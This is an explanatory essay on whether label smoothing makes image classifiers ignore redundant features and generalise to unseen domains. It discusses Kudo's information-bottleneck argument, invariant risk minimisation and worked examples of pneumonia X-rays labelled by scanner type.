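# Does label smoothing make classifiers ignore redundant features and generalise to new domains?

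## Soft targets, redundant features and unseen domains

Label smoothing is a technique for training classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In ordinary training, the target for a photograph of a cow is probability 1 for "cow" and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that 1 and spreads it evenly over all the classes, which makes a soft target. Engineers adopted it because it often makes a network slightly more accurate and less overconfident. In August 2025, Sota Kudo's *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* reported that smoothed networks are also less sensitive to redundant features, the parts of an input that go along with the label but add no information once one knows what determines it. Kudo wrote that this might lead to unbiased models, and to models that work in domains they weren't trained on. Label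 smoothing would be a simple way to get both, since it changes only the labels.

### How the target changes

A neural classifier ends in one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities, p(k) = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(i), and training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy

loss = −Σ q(k) ln p(k),

where q is the target. A one-hot label has q = 1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere, so a single term survives: −ln p(true). Standard training minimises the average of this over the training examples. (Papers often call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.)

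That remaining term reaches zero only at p(true) = 1, and softmax gives exactly 1 only if the true class's score is infinitely far above the others. However wide the gap already is, the loss falls a little more if it widens. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, saw two dangers in this: the network may overfit, and it may become so confident that it adapts poorly. Their remedy was to mix the label with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

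q′(k) = (1 − α) q(k) + α/K.

The number α is the smoothing strength. The true class now gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K.

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, and the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match them. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the gap between their scores, so the best gap between the true class's score and each of the others is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss. A network that matches the targets has a smoothed loss of 0.50, while one that gives the true class 0.9991 and the others 0.0001 each has a loss of 0.83. With one-hot labels, the second network has the lower loss, at 0.001 compared with 0.094 for the first.

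*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rearranges the formula to show why. The smoothed loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of α/K times the sum of the margins, where a margin is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds another class's score. In the example, each extra unit of margin adds 0.01 to the penalty but reduces the ordinary loss by less and less as the margin grows.

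Trained networks do settle near the predicted gap. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, for which α = 0.1 gives a theoretical gap of about 9.1. On validation images, the smoothed network's gaps centred on that value and had fewer extremes than the unsmoothed network's. The paper's formula divides α among only the wrong classes instead of among all classes. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with 10 the gap would be ln 81 instead of ln 91.

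Label smoothing brought a modest gain in accuracy in the early ImageNet experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) reported similar gains in machine translation and a larger one in speech recognition, where the word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0% or below. They also showed that smoothing improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found the same calibration benefit when fine-tuning large language models, with a negligible effect on accuracy, though the benefit faded in smaller models. However, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that the uncertainty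 estimates of smoothed networks are consistently worse for rejecting mistaken predictions.

Label smoothing doesn't use the content of the input, so every cow image gets the same target of 0.91 for its class, whether the cow stands on grass or sand. If smoothing changes which features a network relies on, it must do so indirectly, by changing which features are easiest to learn under the new loss.

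### Cows, camels and shortcuts

The grass and sand example comes from a well-known thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can sort nearly all of them by the colour of the ground, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The thought experiment drew on *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which includes photographs of cows but not camels, although Kudo credits it with training a network on both. In that paper, a commercial tagging service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside did not include the word.

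Beery and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence than the cow example. They trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and tested it on 15 classes of animal in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the locations in its training data and 41.04% of pictures from other locations. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably does not explain the higher error rate.

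In the cow and camel pictures, the animal's shape is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label in every domain. The direction the animal faces is a nuisance feature because it is statistically independent of the label. The ground is a redundant feature because it correlates with the label but adds no information about it once the shape is known. If F is the shape, R the ground and Y the label, the mutual information I(R; Y | F) is zero. Suppose there are as many cows as camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Classifying by the ground alone is then right 90% of the time, while classifying by shape is always right, so adding the ground cannot improve it.

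Networks still use the ground, since nothing in standard training prevents it. With one-hot labels, the ground even continues to help, because on the 90% of pictures where ground and shape agree, using both widens the gap between the scores, and a wider gap always lowers the loss a little.

A redundant feature becomes a shortcut when a model uses it and it then stops predicting the label elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than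 guessing once the positions no longer match, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

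A network could tell the stars and moons apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot show which it uses. Label smoothing's gains on ImageNet were likewise measured on test images much like the training images, so they are not evidence that smoothed networks take fewer shortcuts.

Larger models and datasets have not solved the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that can still rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious associations, also treats vision-language models as prone to them.

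### Two ways to measure success

Domain generalisation means training a model on one or more source domains so that it works in a domain it has never seen. A domain can be a hospital, a country or a camera location. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) defines the problem formally, with several training distributions and one test distribution that differs from all of them. The aim is to minimise expected loss on the test distribution while letting as little information as possible leak from it into training.

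Having several source domains can help because they show which correlations vary between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The share of green pasture changes while the cows look the same, and a method that knows which country each picture came from can use that difference. Label smoothing cannot use this information because it sets the same targets for both countries. This need not be a serious disadvantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets and found that carefully implemented standard training was as good as the state of the art on all of them. Methods designed for domain generalisation had no clear lead over standard training, which is the baseline a smoothed network has to beat.

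Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, where each group is a combination of label and unwanted feature, such as cows on sand. A common test is Waterbirds, which *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes as 4,795 pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, with few birds on a background that doesn't match their type. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), standard training reached an average accuracy of 98% on Waterbirds, with groups weighted by how common they are in training, but only 71% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the figures were 95% and 45%.

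Worst-group accuracy and accuracy on a new domain can give different results. Worst-group accuracy tests how well a classifier copes with one unwanted feature that somebody has already identified and labelled. A new domain may change that feature along with the lighting, the camera and many other things that nobody has listed.

### What Kudo suggested

Kudo's paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. It includes proofs about how smoothing compresses a network's output, a test with a nuisance feature, and saliency maps (pictures of which regions seem to have influenced a prediction) for a redundant feature, but no experiment in an unseen domain. The sentence at issue comes from a closing list of ideas for later studies: "Insensitivity to redundant factors may enable applications toward unbiased models and domain generalization." Kudo calls further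 work on this an intriguing direction but makes no stronger claim.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents label smoothing as a way to improve generalisation outside the training distribution by preventing overconfidence. But the same passage cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which smoothing did not improve the generalisation of large language models.

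To get from Kudo's finding to better performance in a new domain, three things have to hold:

1. Label smoothing reduces the network's reliance on redundant features.
2. Those redundant features are the ones that change between domains.
3. Accuracy in the new domain rises as a result.

There is reason to expect smoothing to reduce reliance on redundant features. Once the shape alone has brought the gap to 4.5, using the ground as well cannot lower the loss further, whereas with one-hot labels it would. But the formula limits the size of the gap without determining which feature produces it. For the cow on the beach, an unsmoothed network might score "camel" 10 points above "cow" and a smoothed one 4.5 points above, and both would be wrong because they relied on the ground. Smoothing does not guarantee mild mistakes either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MaxSup* that it makes networks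 overconfident on the examples they misclassify.

Even if a network drops redundant features, it may drop the wrong ones. A camel's hump and long neck can each be redundant given the other, but a camel has both in any domain. A network that keeps only the hump can't fall back on the neck when a rider hides the hump. A feature that changes between domains also need not be redundant. If a photograph is too blurred to show an animal's shape, the ground beneath the animal is evidence about what it is, and a network that makes good use of its training data will keep that feature.

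Beery and colleagues also trained a camera-trap classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background. The error at new locations fell from 41.04% to 19.56%. At familiar locations it fell from 19.06% to 8.14%, a slightly larger proportional drop, so much of the benefit probably came from making the animal easier to see. Even with cropping, the error at new locations was more than twice that at familiar ones. The crops still contain some background, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that ignoring the background would not close the gap between new and familiar locations.

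Higher accuracy in a new domain would not show that the network had stopped using redundant features, because smoothing might raise accuracy there, as it does on ImageNet, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Measuring errors is enough for someone who only wants fewer of them at the next camera site, but a hospital that needs its diagnoses not to depend on which scanner took the picture has to check directly whether the network relies on the scanner.

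## Deciding whether the unwanted feature is redundant

A hospital that wants its classifier to ignore which scanner produced an image should first check whether that information is redundant in its training data. If it is, methods that compress the input, which on Kudo's reading include label smoothing, may remove it. If the scanner carries information about the label that the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate classifier on the training data will use it, and compression can make the problem worse.

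### A test by conditional independence

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. For a core feature F, an unwanted feature R and a label Y, the information in the two features together splits as follows:

I(F, R; Y) = I(F; Y) + I(R; Y | F).

The last term is zero for a redundant R, so the label is independent of R among pictures with the same F. Kudo also applies the identity to the input X, giving I(F, R; X) = I(F; X) + I(R; X | F), where the last term is never negative. A network that drops a redundant R therefore keeps all its information about the label but usually loses some about the picture.

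The result of the test depends on where the labels came from, so the same feature can be redundant in one dataset and informative in another. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. F is "yes" if the lungs show a cloudy patch, and R is "yes" if the X-ray came from a portable scanner instead of a fixed one.

Suppose first that a radiologist labels the pictures by looking only at the lungs, and writes "pneumonia" whenever there is a patch. Half the pictures show a patch. Staff mostly use the portable scanner for very sick patients, so R matches F in 90% of the training pictures. At a new hospital the correlation reverses, and R matches F in only 10%.

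| Patch (F) | Portable (R) | Share of training pictures | P(pneumonia) in training | Share at new hospital | P(pneumonia) at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| yes | no | 5% | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| no | yes | 5% | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| no | no | 45% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The rows occur at different rates at the new hospital, but the probability of pneumonia in each row is the same, so the best predictor stays the same. A classifier that uses the patch is always right at both hospitals, while the accuracy of one that uses only the scanner falls from 90% to 10%.

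Now suppose the labels come from discharge records. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and blood tests, and most patients who have it go to a ward with a portable scanner, where staff take the X-ray. The patch matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases and the scanner matches it in 90%, and their mismatches are unrelated. The new hospital keeps its portable scanner on a different ward, so the scanner matches the diagnosis in only 10% of cases there.

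| Patch (F) | Portable (R) | Share of training pictures | P(pneumonia) in training | Share at new hospital | P(pneumonia) at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 35% | 0.96 | 15% | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 15% | 0.25 | 35% | 0.96 |
| no | yes | 15% | 0.75 | 35% | 0.04 |
| no | no | 35% | 0.04 | 15% | 0.75 |

Here the best predictor does change. When the patch and the scanner disagree in training, the scanner is more likely to be right, so the best classifier follows the scanner in every row. It is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at the new hospital, while a classifier that uses only the patch would be right 75% of the time in both settings. The patch gives 0.19 bits of information about the diagnosis, and the scanner adds another 0.41 bits.

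Compression has opposite effects on the two datasets. With the radiologist's labels, storing the patch takes 1 bit and storing both the patch and the scanner takes 1.47 bits. Neither gives any errors, so a method that uses the fewest bits needed for the lowest error rate keeps only the patch. With the discharge labels, storing the scanner takes 1 bit and gives 10% errors, storing the patch takes 1 bit and gives 25%, and storing both takes 1.88 bits and still gives 10%. The same method would therefore keep only the scanner.

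### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for domain generalisation in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call a feature invariant if the expected label given the feature is the same in every domain, which is the role of the core feature here. Invariant features are fully informative if, given them, the label is independent of the rest of the input in every domain. They are partially informative if, given them, the label still depends on the rest of the input in at least one domain.

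The fully informative and partially informative cases have different causal graphs. In the fully informative case, the core feature causes the label, and the core and unwanted features together produce the image. The two features are correlated, perhaps because one influences the other or because of how the data were collected, but the unwanted feature is linked to the label only through the core feature. In the partially informative case, the label causes the unwanted feature. The core feature may cause the label, or the label may cause both features. For example, pneumonia clouds the lungs and also puts the patient in the ward with the portable scanner.

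Ahuja and colleagues think that most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, because people label a digit by its shape, not its colour. They make an exception for blurred pictures, where the labeller may rely on the background.

### What invariant risk minimisation can and cannot remove

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the cow and camel example, searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. This is hard to compute, so the usual version multiplies the network's scores by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the network if a small change in w would lower the loss in any domain.

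Adding another training hospital, where the scanner matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases instead of 90%, shows how this helps with the discharge labels. The probability of pneumonia among portable pictures is then 0.9 at one hospital and 0.8 at the other, so no single set of predictions based on the scanner is best at both. Among pictures with a patch, the probability is 0.75 at both hospitals. IRM therefore favours the patch, even though using it lowers training accuracy.

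With the radiologist's labels, the probabilities in the table are the same at every hospital, so a classifier that uses both the patch and the scanner can be the best possible everywhere. IRM therefore gives no reason to drop the scanner, and adding more hospitals would not change that. Removing a redundant feature like this calls for compression rather than IRM, which is a remedy for unwanted features that add information.

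A recent test of IRM on text supports the part about added information. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three text datasets by three mechanisms: the label generated the shortcut, a hidden common cause produced both, or selective sampling made them correlate. The shortcut was always stronger in one training environment than in the other, and it reversed at test time. IRM beat standard training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism. On data like the training data, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse because it gave up a useful predictor. However, the experiment trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and IRM had two environments built to expose the shortcut.

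IRM does worse than standard training on ordinary benchmarks. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy on PACS of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for standard training. PACS tests whether a network can recognise objects in a style it hasn't seen, such as sketches. IRM was 8 to 11 points behind on three other datasets.

### What the theory says compression adds

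Ahuja and colleagues' theorems concern linear classifiers and depend on which feature values occur in training. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. The supports of the core feature overlap if every value it takes in a new domain also occurs in some training domain, even if much more rarely.

Without that overlap, no method can guarantee success in classification. If the training pictures show only healthy lungs and severe pneumonia, with a gap between them, many different boundaries separate the two perfectly. Mild cases at a new hospital may fall where those boundaries give different labels, and the training data cannot determine which boundary is right.

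If every combination of core and unwanted values also occurs in training, standard training and IRM both succeed, even with a classifier that uses the unwanted feature. The table for the radiologist's labels meets this condition because all four rows occur in training, so a classifier that makes no errors on those rows makes none at the new hospital. The theorem assumes unlimited data, however, and a real network may have few training examples from the rare rows and get them wrong. Standard training and IRM are also no longer guaranteed to succeed if the unwanted feature can take new values, for example because the new hospital's scanner makes brighter pictures than any in training.

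Theorem 4 is the one Kudo connects with redundant features. It assumes that the core features are fully informative and overlap, and that there is a gap between the classes, but the unwanted feature can take any value in a new domain. Under these conditions, taking the classifiers with the lowest possible training error and choosing the one whose output has the lowest entropy guarantees success.

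The proof is short. Suppose that in training the unwanted feature is R = A·F + W, where W is random variation that is independent of F and averages zero. A classifier with weight a on F and b on R has the score

a·F + b·R = (a + b·A)·F + b·W.

To reach the lowest possible error, the score must have the right sign for every value of W. Since W can shift the score in either direction, (a + b·A)·F must have the right sign by itself, so removing b·W does not reduce accuracy. Removing it also lowers the entropy of the output, because adding independent noise to a varying quantity always raises its entropy. So for any classifier that uses R, there is another that is equally accurate and has lower entropy, and the best classifier must have b = 0.

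The argument depends on W. If the portable scanner had taken every picture with a patch and no others, there would be no independent variation to delete, so compression could not separate the scanner from the patch.

According to the theorem, standard training fails under these conditions, but only in the sense that its possible solutions include classifiers that use R. In Ahuja and colleagues' simplest example, standard training eventually stops using R, but slowly. By the time the compressed classifier's weight on R has fallen to a thousandth of its weight on F, the standard classifier's weight on R is still at least 0.09 times its weight on F.

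The second half of the theorem gives the opposite result for partially informative features. IRM succeeds with or without compression, while compression without IRM fails. This half covers linear regression, where the target is a number, and requires more than twice as many training domains as the input has dimensions. A hospital network whose images have thousands of pixels could not meet that condition.

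### IB-ERM and IB-IRM in experiments

To turn the theorem into a training method, Ahuja and colleagues replaced entropy with variance, which is easier to compute. For a given variance the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a small variance puts a ceiling on the entropy. The loss, summed over the training domains e, is

L(e) + λ · (IRM penalty in e) + γ · Var(Φ),

where L(e) is the average loss in domain e and Φ is the network's output or, in the digit experiments, the activations in its last hidden layer. With γ alone the method is IB-ERM (information bottleneck plus standard training). With λ and γ it is IB-IRM, which the paper recommends to anyone who doesn't know which kind of features they have.

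The main experiments use artificially coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In CS-CMNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in all the pictures from one training domain and 90% of those from the other. The remaining training pictures and all the test pictures are coloured at random. The colour is redundant because the shape determines the label. In AC-CMNIST, the task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and the colour follows these noisy labels. The colour matches the label in 80% of pictures in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% at test time, so it is not redundant, as in the discharge records. The other two tests use camera-trap pictures from a location not seen in training and pictures of objects on coloured backgrounds. Ahuja and colleagues class these as fully informative on the assumption that the labellers didn't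 need the background.

| Test accuracy | Core feature | Standard | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| AC-CMNIST | partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Camera traps | assumed fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Coloured backgrounds | assumed fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

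The pattern fits the theory, but the gains are limited. On CS-CMNIST, a network trained without the misleading colours scored 99.0%, so compression closed less than a third of the gap. On AC-CMNIST, IB-ERM's 50.2% is no better than guessing between two classes. IRM's good results there depended on choosing λ with pictures from the test domain, which would not be available for an unseen hospital. With λ chosen using only training-domain pictures, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. On CS-CMNIST, compression helped whether γ was chosen with test-domain or training-domain pictures. The camera-trap gain of 6.6 points comes from three runs, and standard training had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

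Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, combined the two ideas in a single objective for nonlinear networks. For a representation Z and a domain D, it maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ·I(Y; D | Z) − β·I(X; Z).

The middle term penalises a representation if knowing the domain would still help predict the label, which is IRM's idea expressed in terms of information. The last term compresses the representation. The method scored 74.2% on CS-CMNIST. It averaged 64.9% on seven datasets from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of tests, compared with 63.2% for standard training and 62.0% for IRM.

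The paper's digit results, however, don't agree well with the earlier ones. On CS-CMNIST, it reports 11.2% for standard training and 58.5% for IB-ERM, while Ahuja and colleagues reported 60.3% and 71.8%. In its results, compression alone barely beat IRM alone, which scored 58.0%, although theory predicts a clear advantage when the colour is redundant. The paper also tested its own method with only compression or only the invariance term, but the scores (69.5% and 66.9%) are identical on two different datasets, down to the error bars, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that compression helps remove redundant features, but poor evidence of how much it helps.

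### Compressing too much

Theorem 4 considers only classifiers that already have the lowest possible error. A real training loss doesn't require this. It trades errors against compression, which can favour the shortcut even if it is redundant. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) again uses the example of coloured digits. The colour has lower entropy than the shape, so a network that has to compress its input may keep the colour and neglect the shape. The same could happen with X-rays, where a scanner's mark in the corner is much simpler than the texture of a lung.

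In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) prove that a representation must preserve all the information about the core feature to work in every domain. They argue that many domain generalisation methods fail to beat standard training because they lose some of this information while pursuing invariance. Information about a faint patch in the lung, for example, is easy to lose this way.

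*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a newer form of compression that penalises only the information about the input that is unnecessary given the label, I(Z; X | Y). In the discharge dataset, this penalty would still favour the scanner over the patch, because the scanner gives more information about the diagnosis (0.53 bits against 0.19) and incurs a smaller penalty (0.47 against 0.81). The paper's formal setting excludes such cases, since it assumes that the probability of each label given the picture is the same in every domain.

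### Questions to ask of a hospital's pictures

The most useful question is how the labels were assigned. If radiologists assigned them from the lungs alone, without seeing the ward or the patient's history, the scanner is probably redundant. If the labels come from discharge records, insurance codes or written reports, the scanner may not be redundant, because whoever made the diagnosis may have used facts that correlate with the scanner but do not show in the lungs.

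It also matters whether the core feature is fully visible in the image the network receives, as well as in the one the radiologist reads. Shrinking the image to fit the network may erase a small patch. The scanner then becomes evidence about the label, as the ground does when the animal standing on it is blurred.

Noisy labels are harmless for this test if errors are equally common on both scanners. If the radiologist in the example mislabels 5% of pictures at random, the probabilities of pneumonia become 0.95 and 0.05, whichever scanner took the picture. (Kudo's theory has a stricter requirement, that identical inputs never have conflicting labels.) If errors depend on the scanner, the scanner carries extra information about the label. For example, if tired night staff use the portable scanner and call 10% of healthy lungs pneumonia, the scanner is no longer redundant, although the best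 yes-or-no answer for each picture stays the same. The problem is much worse in the discharge dataset, where the best answer itself changes.

One hospital's data can contain several kinds of feature. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, describe clinical data in which the disease causes the symptoms, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and an unrecorded severity. Each kind needs a different constraint, and the wrong one discards useful information, so the hospital should decide separately which kind of feature the scanner, the ward and the patient's age each are.

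Behnam and Wang also use a statistical test of conditional independence that fits this purpose. It predicts two quantities from a third and checks whether the prediction errors are independent. The test assumes that noise is added to each quantity, which suits measurements better than yes-or-no labels. For yes-or-no labels, a second radiologist can grade the lungs without seeing the label or the scanner, and the hospital can compare the share of pneumonia labels on each scanner within each grade. Among pictures with a patch, that share is 100% on both scanners in the first table, and 96% and 25% in the second.

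This comparison needs enough pictures of the rare combinations, and only 50 of the 1,000 training pictures in the first table show a patch and come from the fixed scanner. A difference can also arise because the grades are too coarse. If patches are larger on portable pictures, the scanner will seem to add information that is really about patch size, and finer grades should shrink the gap. If the gap remains, compression is the wrong remedy. The hospital would do better to have radiologists relabel the pictures from the lungs alone, if it wants the network to judge the lungs, or to collect pictures from several hospitals where the link between scanner and diagnosis varies.

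## Setting the smoothing strength and knowing what it compresses

Kudo argues that label smoothing is a form of compression, based on a proof about the network's final output. The proof holds under its assumptions, but it gives little reason to expect a smoothed network to ignore redundant features. By the proof's measure, the output of a network with standard training already contains nothing about the picture beyond its label, so raising the smoothing strength α removes information about the label.

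### The information bottleneck

Mutual information can also be written as I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B). The entropy H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) is the uncertainty about A in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains after learning B. For ten equally common classes, the entropy of the label is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

The information bottleneck is the aim of keeping information about the label while discarding other information about the input. For an input X and label Y, the task is to find a representation T, computed from X alone, that

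maximises I(T; Y) subject to I(X; T) ≤ r.

The bottleneck curve shows the highest possible I(T; Y) for each limit r. Kudo uses the empirical curve, computed with probabilities from the training set alone.

Both quantities are hard to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a network can be trained on. Their network turns each picture x into the mean and spread of a normal distribution, draws a code z at random from it, and classifies the picture from that code. The loss for a picture with label y is

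−E[ln q(y | z)] + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z)),

where E is the average over random draws, q is the classifier and r is a fixed reference distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p ln(p/r), is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first term falls as the code becomes more informative about the label. The second puts a ceiling on the information about the picture, since a code with the same distribution for every picture carries none.

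On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this method misclassified 1.13% of test pictures, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.40% for label smoothing. It did best when the code carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about the picture. The error rate rose sharply once a high β reduced the code to less than 3.32 bits, too few to tell ten digits apart.

### How the three losses differ

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, studied a close relative of label smoothing called the confidence penalty. It subtracts β times the entropy of the network's output from the ordinary loss, so confident predictions cost more. If p is the output and u the uniform distribution, the two losses are, apart from constants:

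label smoothing: −(1 − α) ln p(y) + α · KL(u ‖ p)

confidence penalty: −ln p(y) + β · KL(p ‖ u)

Apart from their weights, the two penalties differ only in the order of u and p, but the order matters for very confident predictions. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9991 and each of nine others 0.0001, KL(u ‖ p) is 5.99 and KL(p ‖ u) is 2.29. If the nine small probabilities each fall to one in a hundred million, KL(u ‖ p) rises to 14.28, while KL(p ‖ u) can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, built a family of penalties with these two at its ends. They proved that label smoothing is the only member whose penalty becomes infinite when the network gives some class a probability of zero.

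Kudo connects the confidence penalty to the variational bottleneck by treating the predicted class as the code, T. T is drawn at random according to the network's output probabilities, and the classifier q repeats it. The chance that T is right is p(y), so the first term of the confidence penalty is the logarithm of an average, −ln E[q(y | T)], whereas the variational bottleneck has the average of a logarithm, −E[ln q(y | T)].

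With such a simple classifier, that swap would make the variational loss infinite whenever the network left any probability on a wrong class, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kudo describes the three methods as qualitatively alike, which is fair because each balances fitting the label against staying close to a fixed distribution. The proof about label smoothing does not depend on this similarity.

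### Why changing α traces the curve

The proof assumes that identical training inputs always have the same label, and that the model can give any probabilities to each training example, regardless of what it gives the others. Kudo notes that benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally satisfy the first assumption, but that a dataset in which several doctors diagnose the same patient may not.

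Since T is computed from X, it cannot contain more information about the label than about the picture, so I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; T). I(T; Y) also cannot exceed H(Y), the total information in the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that when each input has one label, the information bottleneck curve reaches both limits, rising along the diagonal I(T; Y) = I(X; T) up to H(Y) and then staying flat.

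Label smoothing puts the output on that diagonal. The loss for each example is lowest when the output equals the target, and a fully flexible model can match every target at once. The target depends only on the label, so once the label is known, the picture gives no further information about T, and I(X; T) equals I(T; Y). At α = 0 both equal H(Y), because T is always the label, and at α = 1 both are zero, because the output is uniform. Both change continuously with α, so the values in between cover the whole diagonal.

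With K equally common classes, the information is log₂ K minus the entropy of the soft target. For ten classes, this gives:

| α | Target for the true class | Best gap between scores | Information in T about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | 3.32 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 2.60 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 1.62 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.90 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 0.05 bits |
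| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 bits |

Trained networks produce gaps close to these. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, the scores spanned about 20 points without smoothing, 5 at α = 0.1, 2.5 at 0.5 and 0.8 at 0.9.

The bits in the table describe T, a class drawn at random from the output probabilities, but in practice the prediction is the class with the highest probability. At α = 0.9, the true class gets only 0.19, but each of the others gets 0.09, so the prediction on a training picture is still right. At any α below 1, the full list of probabilities identifies the label, all 3.32 bits of it. In the variational bottleneck, by contrast, the classifier receives only the noisy code, so the prediction can't use any information missing from the code.

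Label smoothing has a technical advantage here, because α sets the position on the diagonal directly. The usual way to explore the curve is to maximise I(T; Y) − β · I(X; T) for different values of β. On the diagonal, I(T; Y) and I(X; T) are equal, so the objective becomes (1 − β) · I(T; Y), which is largest at the top corner for every β between 0 and 1. As Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, changing β then keeps giving the same solution.

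### Tests with and without conflicting labels

Kudo checked the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Flowers-102, which has larger photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Kudo used a different network design for each dataset and raised α from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. All the trained networks lay on the theoretical curve, and standard training (α = 0) was at its top corner.

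The agreement shows that real networks can match their soft targets closely enough for the theorem to apply. It provides little evidence about new pictures, because every point comes from the training set. Müller and colleagues found that a smoothed network's hidden activations for a class can cluster very tightly on training pictures but spread out on validation pictures, so the compression may be weaker on new pictures.

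The result fails when annotators disagree. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, contains 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, or about 51 per picture. Kudo used this dataset to optimise a table with ten probabilities for each picture directly, without training an image classifier, and compared the results with the best outputs under label smoothing. Some of the optimised tables carried more information about the label than those outputs did, for the same amount of information about the picture. Kudo suggests that this is because uniform smoothing ignores which classes resemble each other.

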